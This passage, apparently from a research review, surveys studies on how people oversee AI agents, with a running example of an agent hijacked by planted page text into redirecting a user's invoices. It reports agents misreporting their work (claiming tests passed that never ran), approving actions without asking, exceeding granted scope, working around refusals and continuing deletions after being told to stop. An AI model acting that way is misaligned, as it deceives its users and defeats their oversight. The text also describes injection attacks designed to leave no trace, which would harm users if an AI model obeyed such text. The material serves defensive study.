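The agent deserves much of the credit. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without human help, it avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five give the best idea of what a person adds:

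| Dark pattern | Avoided when alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from roughly ten people, so the individual rows are uncertain. But many failures clearly remained despite oversight, even with an agent that tended to ask.

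Participants often stopped the agent because it did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided the trick without identifying it. This is encouraging for hijacks, because a hijacked agent may do something unrelated to the task. If Ruth had been watching when her agent left the supplier's page and opened her accounting service, she might have stopped it without knowing anything about prompt injection.

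Overseeing the agent also made it harder to pay attention to the page. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. That difference could be due to chance, but the interviews support the same conclusion. Several people had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's plan in one panel and the browser in another, and people often missed actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent was doing something, which left them less attention for judging whether it should.

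In one respect, the study probably makes oversight look better than it is, because its participants watched a recording in a session with researchers and had no other work to do. Users at home are often doing something else.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Many users will look only at the agent's result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check results. The study involved programming errors, not attacks, but it shows what happens when something is wrong and nothing draws attention to it.

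Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent error, which passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Smart glasses recorded where people looked, and a watch recorded signals such as heart activity.

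The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often their checks couldn't have revealed the error. For example, one program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. People produced evidence that exposed the error in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant.

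The gaze data didn't help distinguish careful checking from careless checking. Across all participants, people who found the error moved their eyes less, but among those who found one error and missed another, most of the differences in gaze disappeared and one reversed. Eye-tracking software can't yet establish that a user has checked something. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

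Skill made a difference here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Perhaps knowing the subject helps people find mistakes in an agent's work, but experience using agents doesn't make people more suspicious of them.

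Finding out about earlier mistakes may have helped too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice could explain some of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

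Ruth would have a harder job than these programmers. They knew the checks were incomplete, they had tools for testing the code, and the error was in the code in front of them. Ruth could read every word of her agent's summary and find nothing wrong, because the damage was in her invoice settings.

### Automation bias

People tend to trust the output of automated systems too much and check it too little. Psychologists described this tendency, which they call automation bias, long before language models existed. A closely related problem is complacency, where people monitor a system less because it has been reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails.

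One HAT-Lab participant said they had checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest because those were right. Another said they used to think that AI output needed checking two or three times, but had decided that this agent was fine.

People often have good reason not to check everything an agent does, since doing so would take away most of the benefit of having one. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people said that they checked important work more closely. But an agent's good record is poor evidence that it won't be hijacked. Even after an agent has summarised a hundred pages correctly, the next page may be the first with instructions planted in it. Repeated approval requests also wear down people's attention, a decline known as approval fatigue.

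Automation bias can't explain every failure in these studies. The people who accepted the malicious privacy policy had no agent to trust. The HAT-Lab participants whose agent deleted the attacker's message and its own reply had little left to examine, so urging users to be more sceptical would not help in cases like theirs.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

These experiments make it very likely that users without help miss most hijacks, but they don't establish a rate. The 8.6% comes from one study with unexplained group sizes and no measure of false alarms. People did better when they watched the agent continuously or had the job of checking its code, but they still missed a lot. Their confidence didn't indicate whether they had missed something.

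Real users may notice some things that study participants can't. Ruth knows her suppliers and her usual invoices, while a participant with an invented mailbox doesn't know what is normal there. Ruth also has her own money to lose. But participants had advantages that Ruth won't have. They sat in front of the screen for the whole task and were then asked, by a researcher or in a questionnaire, whether anything was wrong.

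Attacks are also far rarer in everyday use than in an experiment. Every HAT-Lab task contained an attack, and two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code. If a single correct task can make people less careful, as the programming study tentatively suggests, months of correct work would presumably make them even less careful. Newer agents, which attackers hijack less often, would give users even less reason to stay alert. Testing this would mean following people for months as they use their own agents and accounts, and planting attacks there would be hard to justify ethically.

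The experiments also ended too soon to count people who noticed later. Ruth might see nothing wrong on the day and find out three weeks later, when she wonders why the copies of her invoices have stopped arriving.

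## What should an agent show its user?

How much a display can reveal depends first on who wrote it. Ruth might have caught the change to her invoice settings the same afternoon if she had been shown it. Her agent gave her a good summary of the delivery terms, but the summary left out the settings change, which the same agent had made.

### Three records of one run

A run can leave three records. The agent writes its own account, which includes any plan it announces, its comments along the way and its final message. The software around the model can keep a log of the actions it carried out. The service acted on may record what happened to the account. In Ruth's case, they would look roughly like this:

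| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | A correct summary of the delivery terms | The visit to the accounting service and the new address |
| Software log | Supplier's page opened, invoice settings opened, new address typed, "Save" clicked, supplier's page reopened | Whether the service accepted the change, and the planted text, unless the log also stores the pages |
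| Accounting service's record | Old address, new address, time, Ruth's account | The supplier's page, and perhaps the fact that an agent was involved |

Ruth needs both of the last two. The service's record establishes what changed, and the log leads back to the page that caused it.

A software log is independent only if the agent can't edit it, so it shouldn't be stored among files the agent has permission to change. It also has to be readable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) mentions a public collection of agent runs that stores each step as a type of action and a position on the screen. Ruth could not tell from a list of clicks and coordinates that her invoices were going to a stranger.

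### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

A hijacked agent's final message comes from the same model that followed the attacker's instructions, and those instructions can also dictate what the message says. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers at Gray Swan, Meta and elsewhere, describes a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no clue in its final response. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, including some against every model. After a successful attack, the user reads the same sort of message as after a normal run, so they can't tell from it that the agent was hijacked.

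Agents' reports contain little detail even when nobody is attacking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, and compared each agent's final message with the software log. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. Each claim could count for only one action, so a typical report, which made four claims about a session with 59 actions, could cover at most 7% of them. The researchers also had a model reconstruct the list of actions from the report alone, and the reconstruction scored 0.20 out of 1. A perfectly accurate list of four actions would score about 0.13 against a log of 59. Both scores are low mostly because the reports are short, and people want short reports.

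Claims that no logged action supports are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it hadn't run any. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found a supporting action for only 36. They had drawn the sample from several categories of claim, so this isn't a rate for reports in general. A language model doing the same check accepted 66, so a model used to compare reports with logs is likely to accept claims that the logs don't support.

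When an agent departed from its announced plan, its final message also tended to follow the order of the announced steps more closely than the order of the steps it actually took. The study involved no attacks, but if a hijacked agent's report does the same, it will describe the task the user expected.

### What current agents show

Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft, shows its user more than most agents do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its interface. Before the task starts, the user sees a plan and can edit it. During the task, one panel describes each action and summarises groups of actions, while another shows the live browser and keeps screenshots. The descriptions and screenshots remain available after the final answer appears. The user can take over the browser at any point, and OpenAI's Operator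 also let users take over.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely more on text. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents announced plans in prose or kept a task list, commented as they worked, and finished with a message. Only 11.5% of sessions contained any of the model's separate reasoning, and it was usually a few words long. The developer can also look at a diff, which compares the files before and after the agent changed them.

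These interfaces combine text the agent wrote with evidence the software collected, and users can easily treat it all as one record. One person testing Magentic-UI ordered a pizza and some side dishes. The agent wrote in its trace, a step-by-step description of its actions, that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the shop's cart contained only two.

### How 17 developers oversee their agents

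Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep an agent under control. They found four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits before the task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Co-planning means working out the steps with the agent and splitting a large task into small ones.
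- Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking the finished work.

Developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored an agent in real time. One said of the agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between." The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small, so each one finished quickly and the developer could check the result.

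Many developers reviewing an agent's work treated its plan as a good guide to what it had done. Others relied on passing tests or a quick look. One skimmed the work and was satisfied that "it did the right thing based on what it said", which amounts to checking the agent against its own account. A few were much stricter, and one read and approved every line.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all used agents regularly. Somebody like Ruth probably checks less than they do, and she has no test suite for her invoice settings.

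### Plans

A plan takes a minute to read, and the user reads it at the start, when they're most likely to be paying attention. It could reveal an attack that has already influenced the agent, for example through a corrupted memory. A plan would not have helped Ruth, because before her agent opened the supplier's page, it really did plan to read the page and summarise it.

Plans may still prevent some problematic actions by narrowing the agent's task. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four strategies to oversee an agent on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they were visible.

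If software flagged every difference between an agent's actions and its plan, users would see flags constantly. Coding agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, and how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later had to change its code. Software could instead flag only the opening of an account that the plan never mentioned. This flag would appear less often and would have caught Ruth's case.

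### Live views and watch modes

A live view can reveal any attack that visibly takes the agent somewhere odd. It also demands the most attention of any display, because the user has to watch the whole run. Most people testing Magentic-UI wanted to do something else while it worked. When it looked up aquarium prices, it assumed that the customer lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

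A watch mode tries to secure this attention only on sensitive sites, where the agent pauses unless the user stays and watches. OpenAI's Operator launched in January 2025 with a watch mode for sites such as e-mail. This demands less of the user than constant watching, and the user could still notice a hijacked agent opening a mailbox for no reason. But somebody has to choose which sites count as sensitive, and they might leave out Ruth's accounting service. The software can check that the page is in front of the user, but not that the user is thinking about it. Neither display helps with an attack like ShadowLeak, which sent data from OpenAI's servers without showing anything on the screen.

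### Provenance labels

A provenance label would appear beside an action and show where the instruction or data behind it came from. Ruth might see "taken from the supplier's page; not in your request" next to the new invoice address. This is the most direct way to reveal an injection, and one label takes only a second to read.

It's easier to label where data came from than which instruction caused an action. Ordinary software can search for the new address in Ruth's request and in every page the agent has read. It can't as easily establish which sentence made the agent open the accounting service, because the request and the pages reach the model as one sequence. Asking the model would only add to the agent's own account of what it did. A cautious label would include only what the software can establish, such as which pages the agent read before it acted.

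Labels would also appear on many legitimate actions. If Ruth asks her agent to copy a supplier's new phone number into her contacts, the number is supposed to come from the supplier's page. After a few weeks of such labels, she might stop reading them. They'd be more useful if they appeared only when outside data was about to change something important, like where invoices or money go.

### Change summaries and batch review

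A change summary lists what is different after the agent's run. It could reveal altered settings, unwanted orders and deleted files, and it takes much less attention to read than a trace because it leaves out everything the agent only looked at. For the same reason it can miss theft, since an agent that reads a user's e-mails and sends their contents to an attacker may leave the user's accounts unchanged. A good summary would therefore also list what the agent sent and to whom.

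If the agent writes the summary, it can leave things out. For code, software can instead produce a diff from saved copies of the files. The software around Ruth's agent has no earlier copy of her invoice settings, so it would have to build the summary from its log or get the old and new values from the accounting service.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for batch review, in which the agent completes a sensible unit of work and then presents all the changes together as a diff. The user can judge related actions side by side and is interrupted less often. This is a position paper and doesn't test the idea, but the idea fits what the 17 developers preferred to do. Passi worked on both studies, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

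Batch review protects against a hijacked agent only if the changes don't take effect until after the review. A developer's agent can work on a separate copy of the code, where a bad change does no harm until someone accepts it. But Ruth's new invoice address takes effect as soon as the agent clicks "Save", and nobody can recall an e-mail once the attacker has it. A late review is more useful for actions that can be undone. A bad line is also harder to spot in a large batch. Developers in the interviews complained about the volume of code, and about having to review everything again whenever the agent fixed one thing.

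Mitchell and colleagues also suggest occasionally planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them. This could partly make up for the rarity of real attacks by giving someone who has reviewed a hundred harmless batches a reason to keep looking. They also recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs, which could reveal that a summary left out a change of address.

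### Receipts outside the agent

A receipt is a message about a completed action, sent to the user by a route the agent doesn't control, such as a text message from a bank. It can reveal a payment, a new address or a changed password, even if the agent doesn't report it. Each receipt takes a few seconds to read.

A receipt from the service depends least on the agent of all these displays. Like other service alerts, it can miss a theft of e-mails or land in a mailbox the agent sorts, and it arrives after the event. If the service had sent a receipt for the changed invoice address to Ruth's phone while she was still at the till, it would have been hard to mistake for part of a summary of delivery terms.

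### Whether clearer traces help

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the ordinary Magentic-UI interface and often found it long and repetitive. Users and the agent got aquarium prices wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of the six users noticed.

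The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% |

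Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to the tasks. But the participants' explanations suggest that the display mattered too. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with an improved one built around the checklist. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the improved one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either trace, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the improved trace, though with so few participants this could be chance. People who missed an error were more confident with the improved trace, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

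The checklist could mislead people because its better layout made the agent's own account more convincing but no more reliable. The check marks followed the agent's trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met got a green check mark.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, start from a record of the run instead. Their software divides the record into pieces, keeps the source of each one, and groups together what the user asked, what the agent did and what it replied. A model then picks out decisions the user should check and links them to the evidence. On real coding sessions, this grouping helped seven of eight models identify a decision the user later objected to, but the best score was only about 0.52 out of 1. A user like Ruth would have much less to read with this approach. However, a model that reads a hijacked agent's log may also read the text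 that hijacked the agent, and could be hijacked by it too.

### Which displays have faced an attack

Almost none of this evidence involves attacks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested traces against ordinary mistakes, and Sun and colleagues' benchmark covers unstated requirements, altered code and questionable decisions, with no planted instructions. HAT-Lab used injected attacks, but it compared warnings rather than the displays described here. Tang and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier work on human oversight had not examined hostile or deceptive interfaces. Their own experiment, which used recordings of an agent on manipulative websites, comes closest to testing a live view under attack. None of these studies tested watch modes, provenance labels or receipts, so the case for these features rests on reasoning about how attacks work.

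Results on ordinary mistakes may not carry over to hijacks. A wrong aquarium price looks like a right one, but a visit to the accounting service during a task about deliveries stands out in any accurate log. People might therefore notice some hijacks more often than these studies suggest, if they see a record the agent didn't write. They would probably do worse with a display built from the agent's own account, because an attacker can shape that account. Researchers could test this by showing people the same hijacked run in different displays, mixed in with many normal runs to count the false alarms.

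## What does a user agree to by giving an agent a task?

If Ruth's screen had shown her every step her agent took, she would have known about the change to her invoice settings. She still wouldn't have agreed to it, because asking for a summary clearly doesn't give an agent permission to change settings. Other tasks are harder to judge, because people often hand over work without knowing what it will involve.

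### What consent requires

To consent to an agent's action, a user has to know what the agent is going to do, including any consequences that would matter to them. The consent must cover a specific action, such as a particular payment to a particular supplier, and can't extend to whatever the agent finds useful. The user must be able to refuse without losing the rest of the task, and to withdraw consent later, at least for anything the agent hasn't done yet. EU data protection law sets similar conditions for consent to the use of personal data.

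*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists similar requirements for human oversight. The person in charge needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. Someone who sees only the agent's final output may have the authority to act but lacks the information to use it.

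Applying these conditions separately to every click would make agents useless, so consent to a task has to cover the ordinary steps a reasonable person would expect. Someone who hires a decorator implicitly agrees to let him move the furniture, but not to let him sell it.

### Three requests

How much a request settles depends on how much the user leaves for a page to fill in.

| Request | What the user has settled | What a page may supply | What the request doesn't cover |
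|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this page" | The page to read and the kind of answer wanted | Facts for the summary | Changes to accounts, or messages to other people |
| "Finish the setup in this guide" | The goal, and where to find the steps | The steps themselves, including which settings to change | Steps that the setup doesn't need |
| "Pay this invoice to this account" | One payment | The amount and the account number, unless the user typed them | A different payee, or later payments |

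The summary is the easy case because Ruth knows what she is asking for and the agent can write it without changing anything. Software could enforce that limit by blocking the agent's access to her accounts during the task.

It is harder to say what a user has agreed to when she tells an agent to follow a guide. Suppose Ruth wants to connect a new card reader to her accounting service and tells her agent to follow the instructions on a web page. A rule that the agent must never obey text on a page would stop it from doing the job. Ruth has agreed to changes in her settings, and has knowingly left the choice of settings and their new values to the guide. But if one step sends copies of her invoices to a stranger, she hasn't agreed to it just because it appears between two genuine steps.

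Even the payment, which sounds like the most specific task, depends on what "this account" means. If Ruth typed the account number, she chose the payee, and the agent shouldn't pay anyone else. If she meant the number printed on the invoice, she agreed to pay her supplier and assumed the number was theirs. If an attacker had changed that number, the agent could pay exactly the account on the invoice and still do something Ruth never agreed to. Human bookkeepers fall for the same fraud. Asking her only "Pay this invoice?" wouldn't protect her, because she would still assume the money was going to her supplier.

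### Turning a user's wishes into rules

Users can settle some of these details in advance through permissions, which are standing rules about what an agent may do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let these rules differ between users. It divides the process into three stages: the user expresses a wish, the system derives a rule from it, and the system enforces the rule when the agent acts.

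At the first stage, six systems let people write in ordinary language. Five offer fixed choices like those on a phone, such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five don't ask the user for a rule at all. Three use labels that separate private from public data, two provide a structured format for writing rules, and one accepts a user's own program code. (One system appears twice in this count because it offers two methods.)

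Some systems then use the choice exactly as the user made it, while others have a language model translate it. In seven, a model predicts the rule from information such as the task or the user's earlier decisions. At the last stage, twelve systems enforce the rule with ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time. Most of the others use a model to judge each action or to write the code that checks it.

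A good rule can fail at any of these stages. Suppose Ruth writes, "Don't let anyone else get my invoices." A model might turn this into a rule that bans e-mailing invoices but doesn't cover the setting that forwards copies, and ordinary software would then enforce the wrong rule every time.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured this kind of error. A model read the descriptions of 120 tools and sorted them by consequence, such as deleting or spending. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave inconsistent answers for five of them. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, as an attacker's might be.

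Michael and Roesner examined 21 systems for three strengths in particular: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None had all three. Eleven defined their rules formally, but no one had proved that the software enforcing those rules worked correctly.

### What five commercial agents did

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. Where the product allowed it, they gave the agent access to a test mailbox or a folder. They tried tasks under each available setting, then withdrew access to check whether it ended.

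The Claude chatbot offered three permission settings: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for e-mail drafts, Claude sometimes created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that their prompt had implied permission. They concluded that a model was sometimes approving actions without telling the user. Only cutting off the tool could prevent this. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

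The draft was harmless, and the task arguably covered it because the researchers had asked for an e-mail. But a user who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked and can't tell which actions the model will take without asking. The published example involves only a draft, so it doesn't show that Claude would send a message without approval.

Researchers found no way within the Claude Cowork app to cancel its permission to delete files once a user had granted it. The user had to rely on the operating system's controls, where these existed, or uninstall Cowork. According to the permission request, the permission would end with a new task. New sessions did start without it, but the old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened that session.

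ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that had a permission attached, with no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex had a clearly marked switch for automatic review, off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

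These findings apply to the versions available between May and July 2026, and the companies may have changed the products since. Anyone who relies on "Needs approval" can test the current version by requesting a harmless draft. If the draft appears without an approval request, the setting doesn't always require approval. A single approval request doesn't show that the agent will always ask, because the researchers saw automatic approval only some of the time.

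### Approvals with limits

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. When a user answers "Always allow" to an MCP tool, they usually approve any use of that tool. A user who chose this to let an agent e-mail a brochure to one customer may also have approved later e-mails to anyone, with any attachment.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program designed to make these approvals narrower. ConLeash describes each proposed action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the action has, such as reading or deleting. A new action runs without a question if it is no broader in any of these four respects than the limits the user has already approved. If it is broader in even one, ConLeash asks again and offers several limits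 to choose from, such as this file or this folder. Users can also set absolute rules in ordinary language, and these override any approval.

A language model works out the four properties, and ordinary software makes the decision. The paper's headline delay of 8.2 milliseconds covers only the decision. The model took 4.69 seconds per action, although storing earlier results could reduce this.

On a benchmark of 984 action sequences, ConLeash caught 99.4% of the steps it should have stopped and allowed 98.3% of the harmless ones. A model generated the sequences, and the researchers worked out the right answers by simulating their own consent process. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether ConLeash applies its own rules correctly, not whether those rules match what people want.

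The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 actions went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, and a general "Always allow" flagged none. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model checks actions for danger, stopped six. The researchers acknowledge that auto mode wasn't designed to remember the limits of earlier approvals, so this isn't a failure rate. But it let an agent delete a folder in a different project from the one the developer had approved.

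Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" or "Always allow". They did three tasks with each, and gave lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash. In three further tasks they wrote their own absolute rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. It failed on vague rules such as "don't touch my photos".

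More frequent lasting approvals are good only if people choose sensible limits. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Some may have done the same with ConLeash, though the narrower limits would still reduce the damage. The study didn't show that people gave better answers when an action crossed a limit and ConLeash prompted them again.

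ConLeash would probably have prompted Ruth for approval before her agent changed the invoice address, since permission to read a supplier's page doesn't cover writing to an accounting service. It might not have prompted her during the card reader setup if she had already approved changes to her accounting settings.

### Predicting what the user would say

An agent could also learn from a user's earlier answers and stop asking. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 205 people in the US and had them imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, such as giving a passport number to a travel service. A language model then predicted a person's answer to a question from their other answers, their background, and the choices of people with similar preferences.

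It was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% on the requests where it was most confident, but these were only about a quarter of the total. It also wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a user's past answers, the model scored 66.9%. The test also counted only "always share" and "never share" answers, so it left out every case where the person hadn't settled on a rule and wanted the assistant to ask again.

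Even an accurate prediction of what Ruth would click isn't consent, because she doesn't know about the request and can't refuse it. A prediction can also repeat her mistakes. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues accept that users may still have to decide some cases themselves. Their test covered only data sharing, not actions such as payments.

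### Rules that users write themselves

Yan tested whether users keep better control of an agent when they set the rules themselves. In the study, 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

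One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User decides everything | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
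| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, its difference from the group that decided everything remained statistically significant, but its difference from the model-review group didn't. Yan had later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original randomly assigned participants.

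People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without affecting the task. People couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and only 10 of 35 chose it.

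Some of these approvals may have been real consent. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would find that helpful. Other approvals are harder to explain, and the study can't establish why people who wrote their own rules approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already taken care of safety. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control didn't indicate how much they had blocked.

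The agent in this experiment overreached without an attacker, and no real money was at stake. An attacker could make an unwanted action look more like part of the task, so users may do worse in a real attack than these approval rates suggest.

Another approach turns a user's answer in one case into a broader rule. Yan describes an assistant that does this in Janus, a platform that Brigham and colleagues released in July 2026 for comparing permission designs. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one. Michael and Roesner point out that Janus compares designs built to represent different approaches, not commercial products. Roesner also worked on Janus and on the prediction study, so this research comes from a fairly small group of people.

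### How software practitioners decide

People who use agents at work rarely treat a permission as a complete statement of what they want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Two-thirds of the 107 were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Almost all were more comfortable with read-only access, and 81% were more willing to approve access with clear limits. About 60% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and a similar share ruled out e-mail and other personal information.

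Their comfort with read-only access makes sense if they mainly worry about damaged files. Read-only access offers less protection against a hijacked agent, which can steal whatever it reads if it also has a way to send it out.

Only 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People are probably less careful than they report. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. This is a serious problem for systems that learn from past answers, because they could turn a tired user's approvals into a lasting rule.

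One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects. Its access allowed every change, but the user had agreed to only some of them.

Refusals can be just as unclear. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If Ruth refuses to let an agent open her password file, she might be ruling out only that file, or anything that needs her password. Salerno and colleagues want agents to let users state which they mean, because otherwise a user can refuse one step without refusing what they object to.

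### Scope, expiry and withdrawal

Permission to use the accounting service covers far more than Ruth needs for the card reader. Permission to change the card reader's settings is closer to what she needs, and a permission to make payments could name the payee and a maximum amount. Narrow permissions protect users better but require them to answer more questions, so it makes sense to save the narrowest ones for actions that could cause large losses or are hard to undo.

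Remembered approvals can outlast the situation that justified them unless they expire. A permission given for one task could end with that task, and a longer one could end after a month or after a period without use. Expiry protects people who forget what they have approved, which is probably most people. None of the experiments described here compared expiry times, so there is little evidence about what length would suit users.

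Yan suggests replacing repeated questions with narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the agent could propose a rule allowing messages to that person and keep asking about others. Salerno and colleagues' warning about fatigue applies here too, but the user would at least see the proposed rule and could reject it.

Withdrawal can mean stopping the current task, removing the agent's permission, or cancelling the credential it uses, and users may have to do more than one of these. For example, disconnecting a mailbox in an agent's settings doesn't necessarily cancel the access token, so it is safer to also remove the agent's access in the mailbox's own security settings. Li and colleagues point out that MCP defines no way to withdraw a permission and leaves this to each program that uses it. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users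 change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

A typed instruction to stop isn't a reliable way to withdraw consent. Yan mentions an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It continued after she told it to stop. A stop button needs to cut off the agent's access through ordinary software, so that it works even if the model doesn't follow the user's instructions.

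### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A fixed rule gives the same answer however persuasive the text on a page is. If Ruth's software always asked her before changing where her invoices go, it would still ask when planted text claimed that her accountant had approved the change. But it would also interrupt her when she wanted to change the address. And a simple rule about payments can't distinguish her supplier's account number from an attacker's.

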